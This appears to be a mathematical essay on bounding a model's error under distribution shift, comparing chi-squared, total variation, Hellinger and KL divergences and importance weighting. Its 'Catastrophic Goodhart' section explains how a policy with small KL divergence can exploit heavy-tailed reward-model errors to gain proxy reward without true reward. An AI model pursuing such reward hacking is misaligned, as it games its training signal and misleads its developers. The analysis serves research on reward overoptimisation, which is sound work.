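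A shift of three standard deviations need not be visible in any single feature. Ali and Silvey showed in 1966 that divergences of this kind between normal distributions with the same covariance depend only on the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations, a result that Nielsen and Okamura extend. If 100 independent features each shift by 0.3 standard deviations, that distance is 0.3 × √100 = 3.

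### Situations outside the training distribution

The chi-squared bound can also give no guarantee at all. Suppose P follows Q 99% of the time and otherwise enters situations that Q never produces. The chi-squared divergence is then infinite, while total variation is only 0.01. If the root-mean-square error under Q is 0.01, the total variation bound limits the average error under P to at most 0.02.

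The bound can still be useless if the new situations have a tiny probability under Q. If their combined probability is one in a billion under Q and 1% under P, they contribute at least 0.01²/10⁻⁹ = 100,000 to C. Multiplying the training error by √C then gives a bound of more than 3, which is useless because the error is at most 1. A language model's χ² can therefore be finite but too large to give a developer a useful bound.

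Heavy tails cause the same failure more gradually. The earlier pair of normal distributions with variances 1 and 2 has an infinite C but a total variation distance of only about 0.166.

### Combining the two bounds

In all these cases, a small part of P makes C enormous. The remedy is to treat that part separately. Let A be a set of situations on which the density ratio exists, and split the average error under P into the part from A and the part from everything else:

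1. Outside A, f is at most 1, so this part contributes at most P(outside A).
2. Inside A, the weighting rule turns the average under P into an average of w·f under Q. Cauchy-Schwarz limits this to √(C_A · E_Q[f²]), where C_A is the average of w² under Q with everything outside A counted as zero.
3. Adding the parts gives E_P[f] ≤ √(C_A · E_Q[f²]) + P(outside A).

For the distribution that leaves the training situations 1% of the time, let A contain everything Q can produce. The density ratio on A is 0.99, so √C_A is 0.99 and the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0199. No tighter bound is possible from this information, because a model with an error of 0.01 in every training situation and 1 in every new one has an overall error of exactly 0.0199.

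Total variation gave 0.02, so the combined bound is only negligibly better here. The gain is large when the familiar part of P also shifts. Suppose 99% of P is a normal distribution with mean 1, and the other 1% lies outside the training distribution. The chi-squared bound is then infinite and the total variation bound is 0.396, while the combined bound is 0.99 × 0.0165 + 0.01, or about 0.026.

The set A may also exclude situations that Q does produce. For a given probability left outside A, it is best to exclude the situations with the largest density ratios, because C_A is the average of w under P with everything outside A counted as zero. Any cut-off on the density ratio gives a valid bound, so an analyst who knows P, Q and the training error can try several and keep the smallest bound.

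For the normal distribution with mean 3, excluding values above 4.2 reduces the bound to about 0.286, whereas both original bounds were at least 0.87. The largest possible average error, given the limit of 1 and the root-mean-square error of 0.01, is about 0.27. The original bounds were loose at μ = 3 mostly because each used only one piece of information. For the pair with variances 1 and 2, excluding values more than 5 away from zero gives a bound of about 0.0145, even though C is infinite.

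The cut-off can also make estimation easier. On A the density ratio can't exceed the cut-off, so C_A is an average of a bounded quantity under P. Developers of a language model can compute the density ratio of any sampled answer from the probabilities that the old and new models give it, and can estimate C_A and P(outside A) from the new model's samples. The value of C, however, may depend almost entirely on answers too rare to appear in those samples.

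Germain and colleagues published a bound with this structure for weighted collections of classifiers. They observed that the error rate of a classifier drawn at random from the collection equals half the probability that two drawn classifiers disagree, plus the probability that both are wrong (the joint error). Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so they measure it directly on target inputs, and only the joint error has to be carried over from the source distribution. One version of their theorem multiplies the square root of the joint error by the square root of the coverage coefficient on the situations that the source covers. The uncovered situations add a term no larger than their probability under the target.

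*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes this as a different approach from the earlier bounds, because the divergence weights the source error instead of being added to it as a separate term. Germain and colleagues concluded that learning should concentrate on regions where the source data are informative, and their algorithm based on this bound outperformed the previous one of its kind.

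Another version of their theorem multiplies the joint error, rather than its square root, by the maximum density ratio. This version gives a better bound when the joint error is tiny and the maximum ratio is moderate, for the same reason that a maximum ratio gave the stronger guarantee against one-in-a-million failures.

### A bound based on Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, combine the variance and the range of the error in a single formula. They use the Hellinger distance H, for which H² = 1 − Σ√(P(x)·Q(x)). It always lies between 0 and 1, so it stays finite when P leaves the training distribution. Let s = 1 − (1−H²)², and let μ_f and σ be the mean and standard deviation of f under Q. For f between 0 and 1, their bound is

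E_P[f] ≤ μ_f + 2σ√(s(1−s)) + s·(1 − μ_f − σ²/(1−μ_f)),

provided H is not too large for the given mean and variance. The middle term shrinks with the spread of the training errors. The last one does not vanish, and for a model with no errors under Q the whole bound equals s. It has to be at least that large, because a distribution that gives probability s to entirely new situations, and otherwise follows Q, lies at exactly this Hellinger distance.

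The bound treats the model as a black box and requires only the mean, variance and largest possible value of its loss. Earlier certificates often needed limits on how sharply a network's output could change, which are hard to compute for large networks. Weber and colleagues could therefore apply their bound to full-sized image classifiers on ImageNet, where they report the first non-vacuous certified guarantee.

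The table compares the bounds on the average error under P when Q is standard normal and the root-mean-square error under Q is 0.01. The Hellinger column uses the least favourable error mean and variance consistent with that value.

| Target distribution P | Chi-squared | Total variation | Hellinger | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 1, variance 1 | 0.0165 | 0.393 | 0.233 | 0.0165 |
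| Normal, mean 2, variance 1 | 0.074 | 0.693 | 0.642 | 0.068 |
| Normal, mean 3, variance 1 | 0.900 | 0.876 | 0.901 | 0.286 |
| Normal, mean 0, variance 2 | infinite | 0.176 | 0.068 | 0.0145 |
| 99% Q, 1% new situations | infinite | 0.0200 | 0.0201 | 0.0199 |
| 99% normal with mean 1 and variance 1, 1% new situations | infinite | 0.396 | 0.240 | 0.026 |

The combined bound is the smallest, or tied for smallest, in every row, but it requires the most knowledge. The analyst must know how the density ratio varies across situations, whereas each of the other bounds summarises the whole shift in one number.

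### Variance or range in federated policy learning

In *Federated Offline Policy Learning*, Carranza and Athey (2023) derive both a total variation and a chi-squared bound for the same problem. Suppose several hospitals hold records of treatments and outcomes that they can't share. A central server combines updates computed at each hospital into one treatment policy for a weighted mixture of their patients. For a single hospital, P is the distribution of its own patients and Q is the mixture. Carranza and Athey bound how much worse the shared policy does for that hospital's patients than the best policy available for them. Their bound is the corresponding loss on the mixture plus a term for the shift.

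In Carranza and Athey's main result, the shift term is proportional to TV and to the largest possible size of the scores used to estimate a policy's value. They call this term "inherently irreducible" in the sample size. A simulation shows the effect with three data sources, one of which differed from the others and supplied very little of the data. With enough data in total, the shared policy did worse for that source than a policy trained on an equally large sample from that source alone. When they gave the unusual source more weight in the mixture, the shared policy no longer did worse for it, though it did slightly worse for the others.

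The alternative bound replaces TV with √χ² and the largest score with the root-mean-square score. Each score estimates what a treatment would have achieved for a patient. It starts from a predicted outcome and, if the patient actually received the treatment, adds the prediction's error divided by the probability of receiving it. For a treatment given to 1% of patients, this multiplies the error by 100, but only for one patient in 100, so the root-mean-square size of the correction is only about ten times the typical error. A bound based on the largest score has to use the factor of 100.

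Here, however, the chi-squared version lacks its usual advantage. The chi-squared factor multiplies the size of the scores, which include the rewards themselves, rather than the error of a fitted model. More training data does not reduce that size, so this shift term is as irreducible as the one it replaces.

The chi-squared bound is also harder to split by source of shift. Total variation is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence, and KL divergence adds up over the parts of a distribution. Carranza and Athey use this to split their main shift term into contributions from differences in patients, in how hospitals choose treatments, and in outcomes. If two hospitals are known to choose treatments in the same way, the treatment contribution is zero. Carranza and Athey point out that chi-squared divergence has no chain rule that would allow such a split. When the parts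 are independent, their coverage coefficients multiply, which is also why C can grow so quickly over the steps of a long task. When outcomes depend on the patient, the coefficients no longer simply multiply, because a change in outcomes counts for more among patients whose density ratio is high.

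## Why a small KL divergence does not give the same protection

KL divergence does have a chain rule. Developers usually penalise it when they train a language model on a learned reward, to try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. But KL divergence can stay small while chi-squared divergence is enormous. A small KL divergence limits the average error only if very large errors are extremely rare in training.

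### KL, chi-squared and the maximum ratio in order

All three measures summarise how large the density ratio w is when situations come from P:

E_P[log w] ≤ log E_P[w] ≤ log(max w).

The left-hand side is the KL divergence, and the middle term is log C. The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the second holds because an average never exceeds a maximum. In the example with short, medium and long answers, the three terms are 0.227, 0.457 and 1.099.

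KL divergence and log C both belong to the family of Rényi divergences. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is log E_Q[w^α]/(α−1). It tends to KL as α falls to 1, equals log C at α = 2, and tends to the log of the maximum density ratio as α grows. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that it never decreases as the order rises. They also give a case where the order makes no difference. If P is Q restricted to an event A, then w is constant on A and every order gives −log Q(A). If a tenth of the answers under Q are long, restricting Q to long answers gives a divergence of log 10, or about 2.30, at every order.

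A small χ² guarantees a small KL, but when w varies among the situations that P produces, χ² can be arbitrarily large even if KL is small. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) points out that KL cannot be bounded from below in terms of chi-squared divergence.

### A weaker condition on the ratio needs a stronger one on the error

Hölder's inequality generalises Cauchy-Schwarz. For any α and β above 1 with 1/α + 1/β = 1,

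|E_P[f]| ≤ (E_Q[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_Q[|f|^β])^(1/β).

Setting α = β = 2 gives the uncentred chi-squared bound. With α = 4/3, large density ratios increase the first factor less, but β is then 4, so the average fourth power of the error must be finite. As α falls towards 1, the first factor tends to 1 and the second to the largest error. As α grows, the bound approaches the maximum density ratio times the average absolute error of f, which only has to be finite.

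Jiao, Han and Weissman (2016), in *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements*, use a centred version, with w − 1 in place of w and f − μ in place of f. At α = 1 it gives twice the total variation distance times the largest deviation of f from its mean. They study the bias that arises when an analyst picks one of n measurements after seeing the data. If the measurements have normal-like tails with standard deviation σ, the chosen one exceeds its true mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ², the limit is σ√(n−1). For a million measurements, these limits are about 5.3σ and 1,000σ. They conclude that the appropriate divergence depends on the tails of the distribution.

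KL divergence falls outside the Hölder bounds altogether. It can be finite even when E_Q[w^α] is infinite for every α above 1, so a finite KL combined with a finite moment of the error, however high, is not enough. The corresponding bound uses an exponential instead. It is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality: for any function g,

E_P[g] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^g].

The proof again uses the weighting rule and Jensen's inequality:

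1. log E_Q[e^g] ≥ log E_P[e^g/w], because weighting by 1/w turns averages under P back into averages under Q, leaving out any situations that P never produces.
2. log E_P[e^g/w] ≥ E_P[g − log w], by Jensen's inequality.
3. The right-hand side is E_P[g] − KL(P‖Q), and rearranging gives the result.

Now let g be c·(f − μ), where μ is the average error under Q and c is any positive number. Dividing by c gives

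E_P[f] − μ ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^(c(f−μ))]) / c.

The KL bound is useful only if E_Q[e^(cf)] is finite for some positive c. In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) take this requirement as a sign that the bound is unsuitable for quantities dominated by rare outcomes. Suppose the error f exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under Q, for every x above 1. Its variance is 0.75, so the chi-squared bound applies, but the KL bound does not because e^(cx) grows so much faster than x³ that E_Q[e^(cf)] is infinite for every positive c.

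*Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) lists this inequality alongside the chi-squared and total variation bounds and several others, with the condition each one places on the error.

### An event with probability one in a million

Suppose an event A has probability one in a million under Q and 0.1 under P, while all other situations have the same relative frequencies under both. The density ratio of P to Q is 100,000 on A and about 0.9 elsewhere.

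| Measure | Three answer types | One-in-a-million event | What must be finite under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.227 | 1.06 | Average of e^(cf), for some c > 0 |
| log C | 0.457 | 9.21 | Average of f² |
| log of maximum ratio | 1.099 | 11.51 | Average of \|f\| |

KL is only about 1.06 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) because it averages the logarithm of w. The ratio of 100,000 on A contributes its logarithm, about 11.5, one time in ten. C averages w itself, so the same ratio contributes 100,000 one time in ten, and C is about 10,001.

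If the model is wrong by 1 on A and correct everywhere else, its root-mean-square error under Q is 0.001 and its average error under P is 0.1. The chi-squared bound on the error under P is √10,001 × 0.001, or about 0.100004, which is almost exact.

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality with the best choice of c also gives 0.1, as does total variation. KL works here because the error can't exceed 1, but its bound hardly improves when the failure becomes rarer. If Q(A) were one in a trillion, a KL of 1.06 would still allow P(A) to be about 0.045, while the chi-squared limit, with C held at 10,001, would fall from 0.1 to 0.0001.

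If errors can be arbitrarily large, a bound on KL does not bound the average error under P. Suppose A has probability q under Q and p = 1/log(1/q) under P, and the error is 1/√q on A and 0 elsewhere. The root-mean-square error under Q is then 1 for every q, and KL is at most p·log(1/q) = 1. But C, which is about p²/q, and the average error under P, which is p/√q, both grow without limit as q approaches 0.

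| q | p | KL | C | Average error under P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.072 | 0.74 | 5,240 | 72 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.036 | 0.84 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 36,000 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 0.018 | 0.91 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |

Even a KL divergence close to zero does not limit the average error under P. Squaring p makes KL tend to zero as q shrinks, but the average error still grows without limit. At q = 10⁻²⁴, KL is about 0.015 and the average error is over 300 million. Therefore, no bound on E_P[f] can depend only on KL and the root-mean-square error under Q.

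### Catastrophic Goodhart

The error function in the table changes from row to row, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for a single fixed reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. If U is heavy-tailed under the starting policy Q and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε. Such a policy can be built by raising the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. Those rewards are all larger than t, so they add at least about c to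 the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/Q(U > t)), which for a heavy tail approaches zero as t grows.

The result also applies to language models because appending a token is deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can make every text whose reward is above the threshold more likely by the same factor. By the chain rule, the policy's average KL per token is no larger than its KL for the whole text.

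If the true reward V is light-tailed, its average can't rise much when KL is small, by the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. In the limit, such a policy gains unlimited proxy reward while its true reward is no better than the starting policy's. This part of the argument does not require V and X to be independent.

Suppose errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that makes such errors once in 100 answers raises the average error by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 and a χ² of about 100,000. A second policy that makes errors above a million once in 100,000 answers raises the average error by the same amount, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003, while its χ² is 100 million. By the centred bound, any policy that raises the average error by 15 must have a χ² of at least 15²/0.75 = 300.

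The chi-squared bound also fails when the error has infinite variance under the original distribution. This happens, for example, if the error exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5, even though its mean is finite. A policy that makes errors above 100 million once in 20 million answers then raises the average error by 15 at a χ² of only 0.0025. To rule this out, a developer would have to limit the maximum density ratio, which is 50,000 here.

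In their paper, Kwa and colleagues leave open whether another regulariser would guarantee good outcomes under heavy-tailed errors. One of them has since remarked that chi-squared divergence works where KL does not, but is restrictive in practice because the new policy can't become exponentially more likely than the reference policy to reach any state. Chi-squared regularisation is therefore probably useful only when the reference policy is already capable. The bound on rare failures applies equally to rare successes. With C = 100, if the reference policy finds a solution once in a trillion attempts, the new policy can find it at most once in 100,000.

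### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and 16,000 chat model outputs with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed, but that test is less relevant because RLHF starts from a trained language model.

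Random sampling seldom finds the answers with the most extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found scored about 1.9 above the chat model's average, but its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead give only answers that rank in the top 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's answers by reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out sequences that would raise the reward more for the same KL divergence.

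KL regularisation can succeed when the tails are light. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the e^(V/β) factor raises the true reward exactly as it would if the proxy had no error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that when V is also unbounded, the true reward grows without limit as β shrinks.

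Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. The overoptimisation seen in earlier experiments supports this, since light tails and independence together would prevent it. They also construct a case in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The tails are light and the proxy is unbiased at every value of V. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from answers with V in that middle range, so selecting for ever higher scores can't push the average true reward past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the range a high score favours larger V, so the limit is 1.)

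A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post about the result, objects that without independence nobody can predict whether the outcome will be catastrophic, harmless or good. The theorem shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow.

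Developers can also remove the heavy tail by bounding the reward. This is harmless when extreme scores are mistakes, but clipping the reward of a stock-trading agent would remove any reason for it to avoid enormous losses.

### The case for KL

When the errors have normal-like tails, the KL bound can be much the better of the two. If log E_Q[e^(c(f−μ))] is at most c²σ²/2, choosing the best c in the Donsker-Varadhan bound gives

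E_P[f] − μ ≤ σ·√(2·KL).

In the earlier example, Q is standard normal, P is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, and the error is f(x) = x. The KL divergence is 2, and the KL bound is also 2, which equals the true average error under P. The centred chi-squared bound is 7.3. For somewhat heavier tails that still fall exponentially, Jiao and colleagues add to the KL bound a term proportional to the divergence.

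Birrell and colleagues compared the KL bound on an event's probability with bounds based on Rényi divergences. The KL bound was tighter for common events, but the Rényi bounds were tighter once the event was rare enough. Since both take little computation, they recommend using the smaller bound.

KL is also easier to handle over many steps. *Information from coincidences* (2026) notes that log C adds up over independent steps, just as KL does. When later steps depend on earlier ones, only KL splits into expected per-step terms, so a developer can penalise each token of an answer separately and the penalties will add up to the KL of the whole answer.

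Finally, a developer can estimate KL well by averaging the log density ratio over the new policy's answers, but averaging the ratio itself estimates C poorly for long sequences. If the choice among short, medium and long is repeated independently 100 times, KL is about 22.7 and C is about 7 × 10¹⁹. A typical sequence from the new policy then has a density ratio near e^22.7, or about 7.5 billion, which is about nine billion times smaller than C. An estimate of C from a modest number of samples would almost certainly be far too low.

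## Covariate shift: reweighting data and estimating coverage

Under covariate shift, developers can often do more than bound the error. They have labelled examples from the training distribution Q and usually some unlabelled inputs from the target distribution P. If they know the density ratio w, they can use importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by w so that the weighted average estimates the expected loss under P.

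The Cauchy-Schwarz bound limits the target error of an unadjusted model using only C and the training error. Importance weighting can estimate the target error itself or fit a new model for P, but it requires the value of w at every training example. Chi-squared divergence also matters for importance weighting because it is the variance of the weights.

### Effective sample size

Let ℓ(x) be a model's loss on input x, and let x₁, …, xₙ be training examples drawn from Q. The weighted estimate of the target loss is

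(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ)·ℓ(xᵢ).

This estimate is right on average by the weighting rule. Its variance is Var_Q(w·ℓ)/n, which equals χ²/n if the loss is always 1. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most C/n, because E_Q[w²ℓ²] is at most E_Q[w²]. The same argument bounds the variance of an unweighted average over m examples from P by 1/m. So n weighted examples are roughly equivalent to n/C examples from P, which is called the effective sample size. Analysts compute it from the weights as (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

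If Q is standard normal and P is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, C is about 54.6, and 10,000 training examples are equivalent to about 183 examples from P.

This is only a rule of thumb, because it ignores which examples have the large losses. In the example with short, medium and long answers, C is 1.579, so by this rule 1,000 training answers should be worth 633 answers from the new policy. But with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, they are worth only about 135, because the largest loss falls on the answers with the largest weight. With the losses in reverse order, w·ℓ is nearly constant, so they are worth about 15,400.

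### A learning bound for unbounded weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, analyse what happens when a developer chooses a model by its weighted loss. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the developer knows w. If w never exceeds M, then for any one model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2M·log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2C·log(1/δ)/n).

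The maximum ratio M appears only in the term that shrinks as 1/n. With M = 1,000, C = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the two extra terms add up to about 0.044. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses M but not C, would add 4.3, making the bound useless for a loss that can't exceed 1.

Often no finite M exists. For this case Cortes and colleagues require only that C is finite and that w is never zero. Their bound then holds for all models in a class at once:

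target loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2^(5/4) · √C · [(p·log(2en/p) + log(4/δ))/n]^(3/8).

The pseudo-dimension p measures how varied the class is. The extra term shrinks more slowly, with an exponent of 3/8 instead of 1/2. For p = 10 and the same C, n and δ as before, it is still about 0.59, so the theorem is more useful as proof that weighting works given enough data than as an error bar.

The dependence on χ² cannot be removed in general. If the weights are bounded but vary enough, and the class includes a model that is always wrong, then with a fixed positive probability some model's weighted loss differs from its target loss by at least √(χ²/(4n)).

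Cortes and colleagues tested the role of C on a two-dimensional classification problem where both distributions were mixtures of two Gaussians. C is finite only if the training Gaussians are more than about 0.71 times as wide as the target Gaussians. At a ratio of 0.75, the weighted method's error fell quickly as the training set grew, but at 0.3 it was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

### Whether a learner needs the weights

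Suppose the true relationship is y = x², and a developer fits a straight line to it. Training inputs are standard normal, and target inputs are normal with mean 2 and variance 1. Even with unlimited training data, ordinary least squares gives the flat line y = 1, which has a mean squared error of 34 under the target distribution P. The best line for P is y = 4x − 3, with an error of 2. Weighted least squares converges to that line.

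No straight line matches the true relationship. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) calls such a problem misspecified, and calls a problem well-specified if the model class contains the true relationship.

In a well-specified problem, the weights may only add noise. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study models with a fixed number of parameters. They prove that, under regularity conditions, ordinary maximum likelihood on unweighted training data is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. The density ratio need not be bounded. The target error is of order

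Tr(I_P · I_Q⁻¹)/n,

where I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely one example from P or Q determines the parameters.

For a line through the origin with normal noise, the trace is E_P[x²]/E_Q[x²]. If Q and P both have mean 0, and their variances are 1 and 2, the trace equals 2, so the target error is twice the training error even though C is infinite. An error in the slope produces a prediction error proportional to x, which can't concentrate in the far tails, where w is very large. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound must hold for every possible error function, including ones concentrated in those tails.

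Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified. For misspecified models, they prove that weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases when the density ratio is bounded.

Very flexible models need more care even when well-specified. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study kernel ridge regression, which fits a curve to data while penalising roughness. They assume that the true curve lies in the kernel's function space, the kernel is bounded, and the noise has light tails.

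If w never exceeds B, unweighted kernel ridge regression achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. For a kernel with D independent features and noise of variance 1, the squared error under P is of order BD/n. The developer needs to know only B, and should reduce the roughness penalty as B grows. A method that instead fits only curves no rougher than the true one works well without a shift, but when B grows in proportion to n^(2/3), its worst-case error does not approach zero, whereas that of kernel ridge regression falls as n^(−2/9).

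If only C is finite, Ma and colleagues weight the examples and cap the weights at √(nC). If the size of the kernel's component functions is also limited, the error is of order CD/n, again up to logarithmic factors. Ma and colleagues note that the bound of Cortes and colleagues gives only √(CD/n) here. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) finds that the unweighted method still converges when only C is finite, but not at the optimal rate. If the ratio is bounded by B, E_P[f²] is at most B·E_Q[f²], so a small squared error under Q guarantees a small one under P. A finite C doesn't guarantee this unless the fourth power of the error is also controlled.

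### The case for exp(KL) samples

The variance formula suggests that importance weighting needs a sample larger than C. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) examples are necessary and sufficient, which can be far fewer than C.

Suppose n = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0. Then the average absolute error of the weighted estimate of E_P[f] is at most

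√E_P[f²] · (e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(log w > KL + t/2)).

Under P, log w has mean KL, and the second term is small if log w rarely rises far above that mean. Conversely, suppose n = exp(KL − t) with t large, and log w rarely falls far below its mean. Then even the estimate for the constant function f = 1 will probably be well below 1, because the sample misses most of the outcomes that P produces.

One of their examples compares sequences of independent coin tosses. Let the coin be fair under Q and land heads 70% of the time under P.

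| Number of tosses | KL | Standard deviation of log w under P | log C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| 10,000 | 823 | 39 | 1,484 |

For 100 tosses, exp(KL) is about 3,700 and C is about 2.8 million, but log w varies so much that neither number is a precise threshold. For 10,000 tosses, the gap between KL and log C is about 17 standard deviations of log w, and C overstates the sample size needed by a factor of more than e^600.

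Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2022), in *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals*, give a simpler case in which w is 1,000 for 99% of the outcomes that P produces and a billion for the other 1%. C is then about ten million but exp(KL) is only about 1,150, and a sample size well above 1,000 is enough to represent all but that 1%. Cérou and colleagues recommend KL as a measure of the required sample size on a logarithmic scale, but they warn that the known error estimates are too inaccurate for practical use with finite samples.

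### Average error, mean-square error and the functions allowed

The two accounts measure different errors. The event from the previous section has probability one in a million under Q and 0.1 under P. If we estimate the average of f = 1 from 10,000 training examples, about 99% of the time the sample does not contain the event, every weight is about 0.9, and so is the estimate. If the event occurs once, its weight of 100,000 raises the estimate to 10.9. The typical error is 0.1 and the average absolute error is about 0.2, but the root-mean-square error is 1.0 because squaring makes the rare large errors dominate.

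Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, points out that the mean-square error can be infinite even when the actual error is small with overwhelming probability. A small mean-square error is therefore sufficient but not necessary for importance sampling to succeed.

The accounts also allow different functions. Chatterjee and Diaconis state their error limit in units of the root mean square of f under P. An event with probability 0.1 under P can contribute at most √0.1, or about 0.32 units, to the average, so missing it causes only limited error. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound uses the root mean square of f under Q. No bound on E_P[f] can depend only on that quantity and KL, so developers can't replace C with exp(KL) in the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, however well exp(KL) predicts the sample size for importance weighting.

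Sanz-Alonso shows that about C examples are needed if the functions to be averaged include w itself. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the square of their sum, so as long as the average weight is close to its correct value of 1, the average of w² over n examples is at most about n. That average is the natural estimate of C, so it must be too low whenever n is well below C. The same argument applied to log w gives a required sample size of about exp(KL).

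Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace both thresholds with an exact condition. They consider sequences of problems that may become harder as n grows. The weighted estimate of an event's probability, divided by the true probability, converges to 1 if and only if w_A/n tends to zero for outcomes drawn from P given the event. Here w_A is the ratio of P's distribution given the event to Q. If the event is certain, w_A equals w, so n must be much larger than w for nearly all outcomes drawn from P.

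A sample much larger than C always meets this condition, because C is the average of w under P. If log w is usually close to its average under P, nearly all values of w are near exp(KL) on a logarithmic scale, and a much smaller sample suffices. In the one-in-a-million example, exp(KL) is about 3, but w is 100,000 for a tenth of outcomes under P, so the estimate stabilizes only when n is well above 100,000.

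### Why coverage is hard to estimate

In the same example, an estimate of C can be badly wrong. The true value is about 10,001. In the 99% of 10,000-example samples that miss the event, the estimate, which is the average of w², is 0.81, although C can never be less than 1. If the event occurs once, the estimate is about a million, which is 100 times too high.

An estimate below 1 is at least a warning, but a common correction, dividing the weights by their sum, removes it. Cortes and colleagues note that this keeps each weight below 1 but biases the estimate. In a sample without the event, all the normalised weights are equal, so the computed effective sample size is the full 10,000 and the estimate of C is exactly 1.

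Estimating the variance of the weighted average from the same data is no safer. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance, this estimated variance will probably fall below it by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however far apart P and Q are. They propose instead to check the average share of the total weight held by the largest single weight, and to accept the sample if this share is below a threshold such as 0.01. They also construct a distribution for which this check wrongly accepts the sample. It also fails for the one-in-a-million event, because the average share at n = 10,000 is about 0.009.

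A sample from P would be much more informative in this example. Since C is the average of w under P, 100 target inputs would contain the event about ten times and give an estimate near 10,000. But this requires knowing w, which developers usually have to estimate under covariate shift. If the event is absent from 10,000 training inputs, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability under Q is below about 0.0003. Combined with a target frequency of 0.1, this implies that C is at least about 33. The data give no upper limit on C, because they are also consistent with a Q that never produces the event, which would make C infinite.

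The reverse divergence, χ²(Q‖P), is easier to bound. For their treatment problem, Csillag and colleagues show that the squared error of any model that predicts who was treated gives an upper bound on it, even if unrecorded factors influenced the choice of treatment. The bound can be very loose. In a randomised trial that treats half the patients, the bound without reweighting is 4, but the divergence is zero and could not exceed 1 however that half was chosen.

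### Truncated and estimated weights

The usual remedy for extreme weights is to cap them at some value τ, which reduces the variance but biases the estimate downward. For a loss between 0 and 1, this bias is at most the probability under P that w exceeds τ, which is at most C/τ by Markov's inequality. Ma and colleagues use a cap of √(nC), so the bias is at most √(C/n), the same order as the random error.

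Capping reduces the weight of examples that are rare in training and much more common in the target, so it can hide the failures that a safety test is meant to find. In the one-in-a-million example with n = 10,000, this cap is about 10,000, which lowers the average estimate of the event's probability under P from 0.1 to 0.01.

In the classification experiment of Cortes and colleagues, capping the weights made no difference until they capped the largest 1%, which made performance worse. They expect capping to be less useful when large weights reflect the true ratio rather than errors in estimating it. They also tried grouping examples with similar weights and giving each example its group's average weight, choosing the number of groups by cross-validation. This converged faster than standard weighting.

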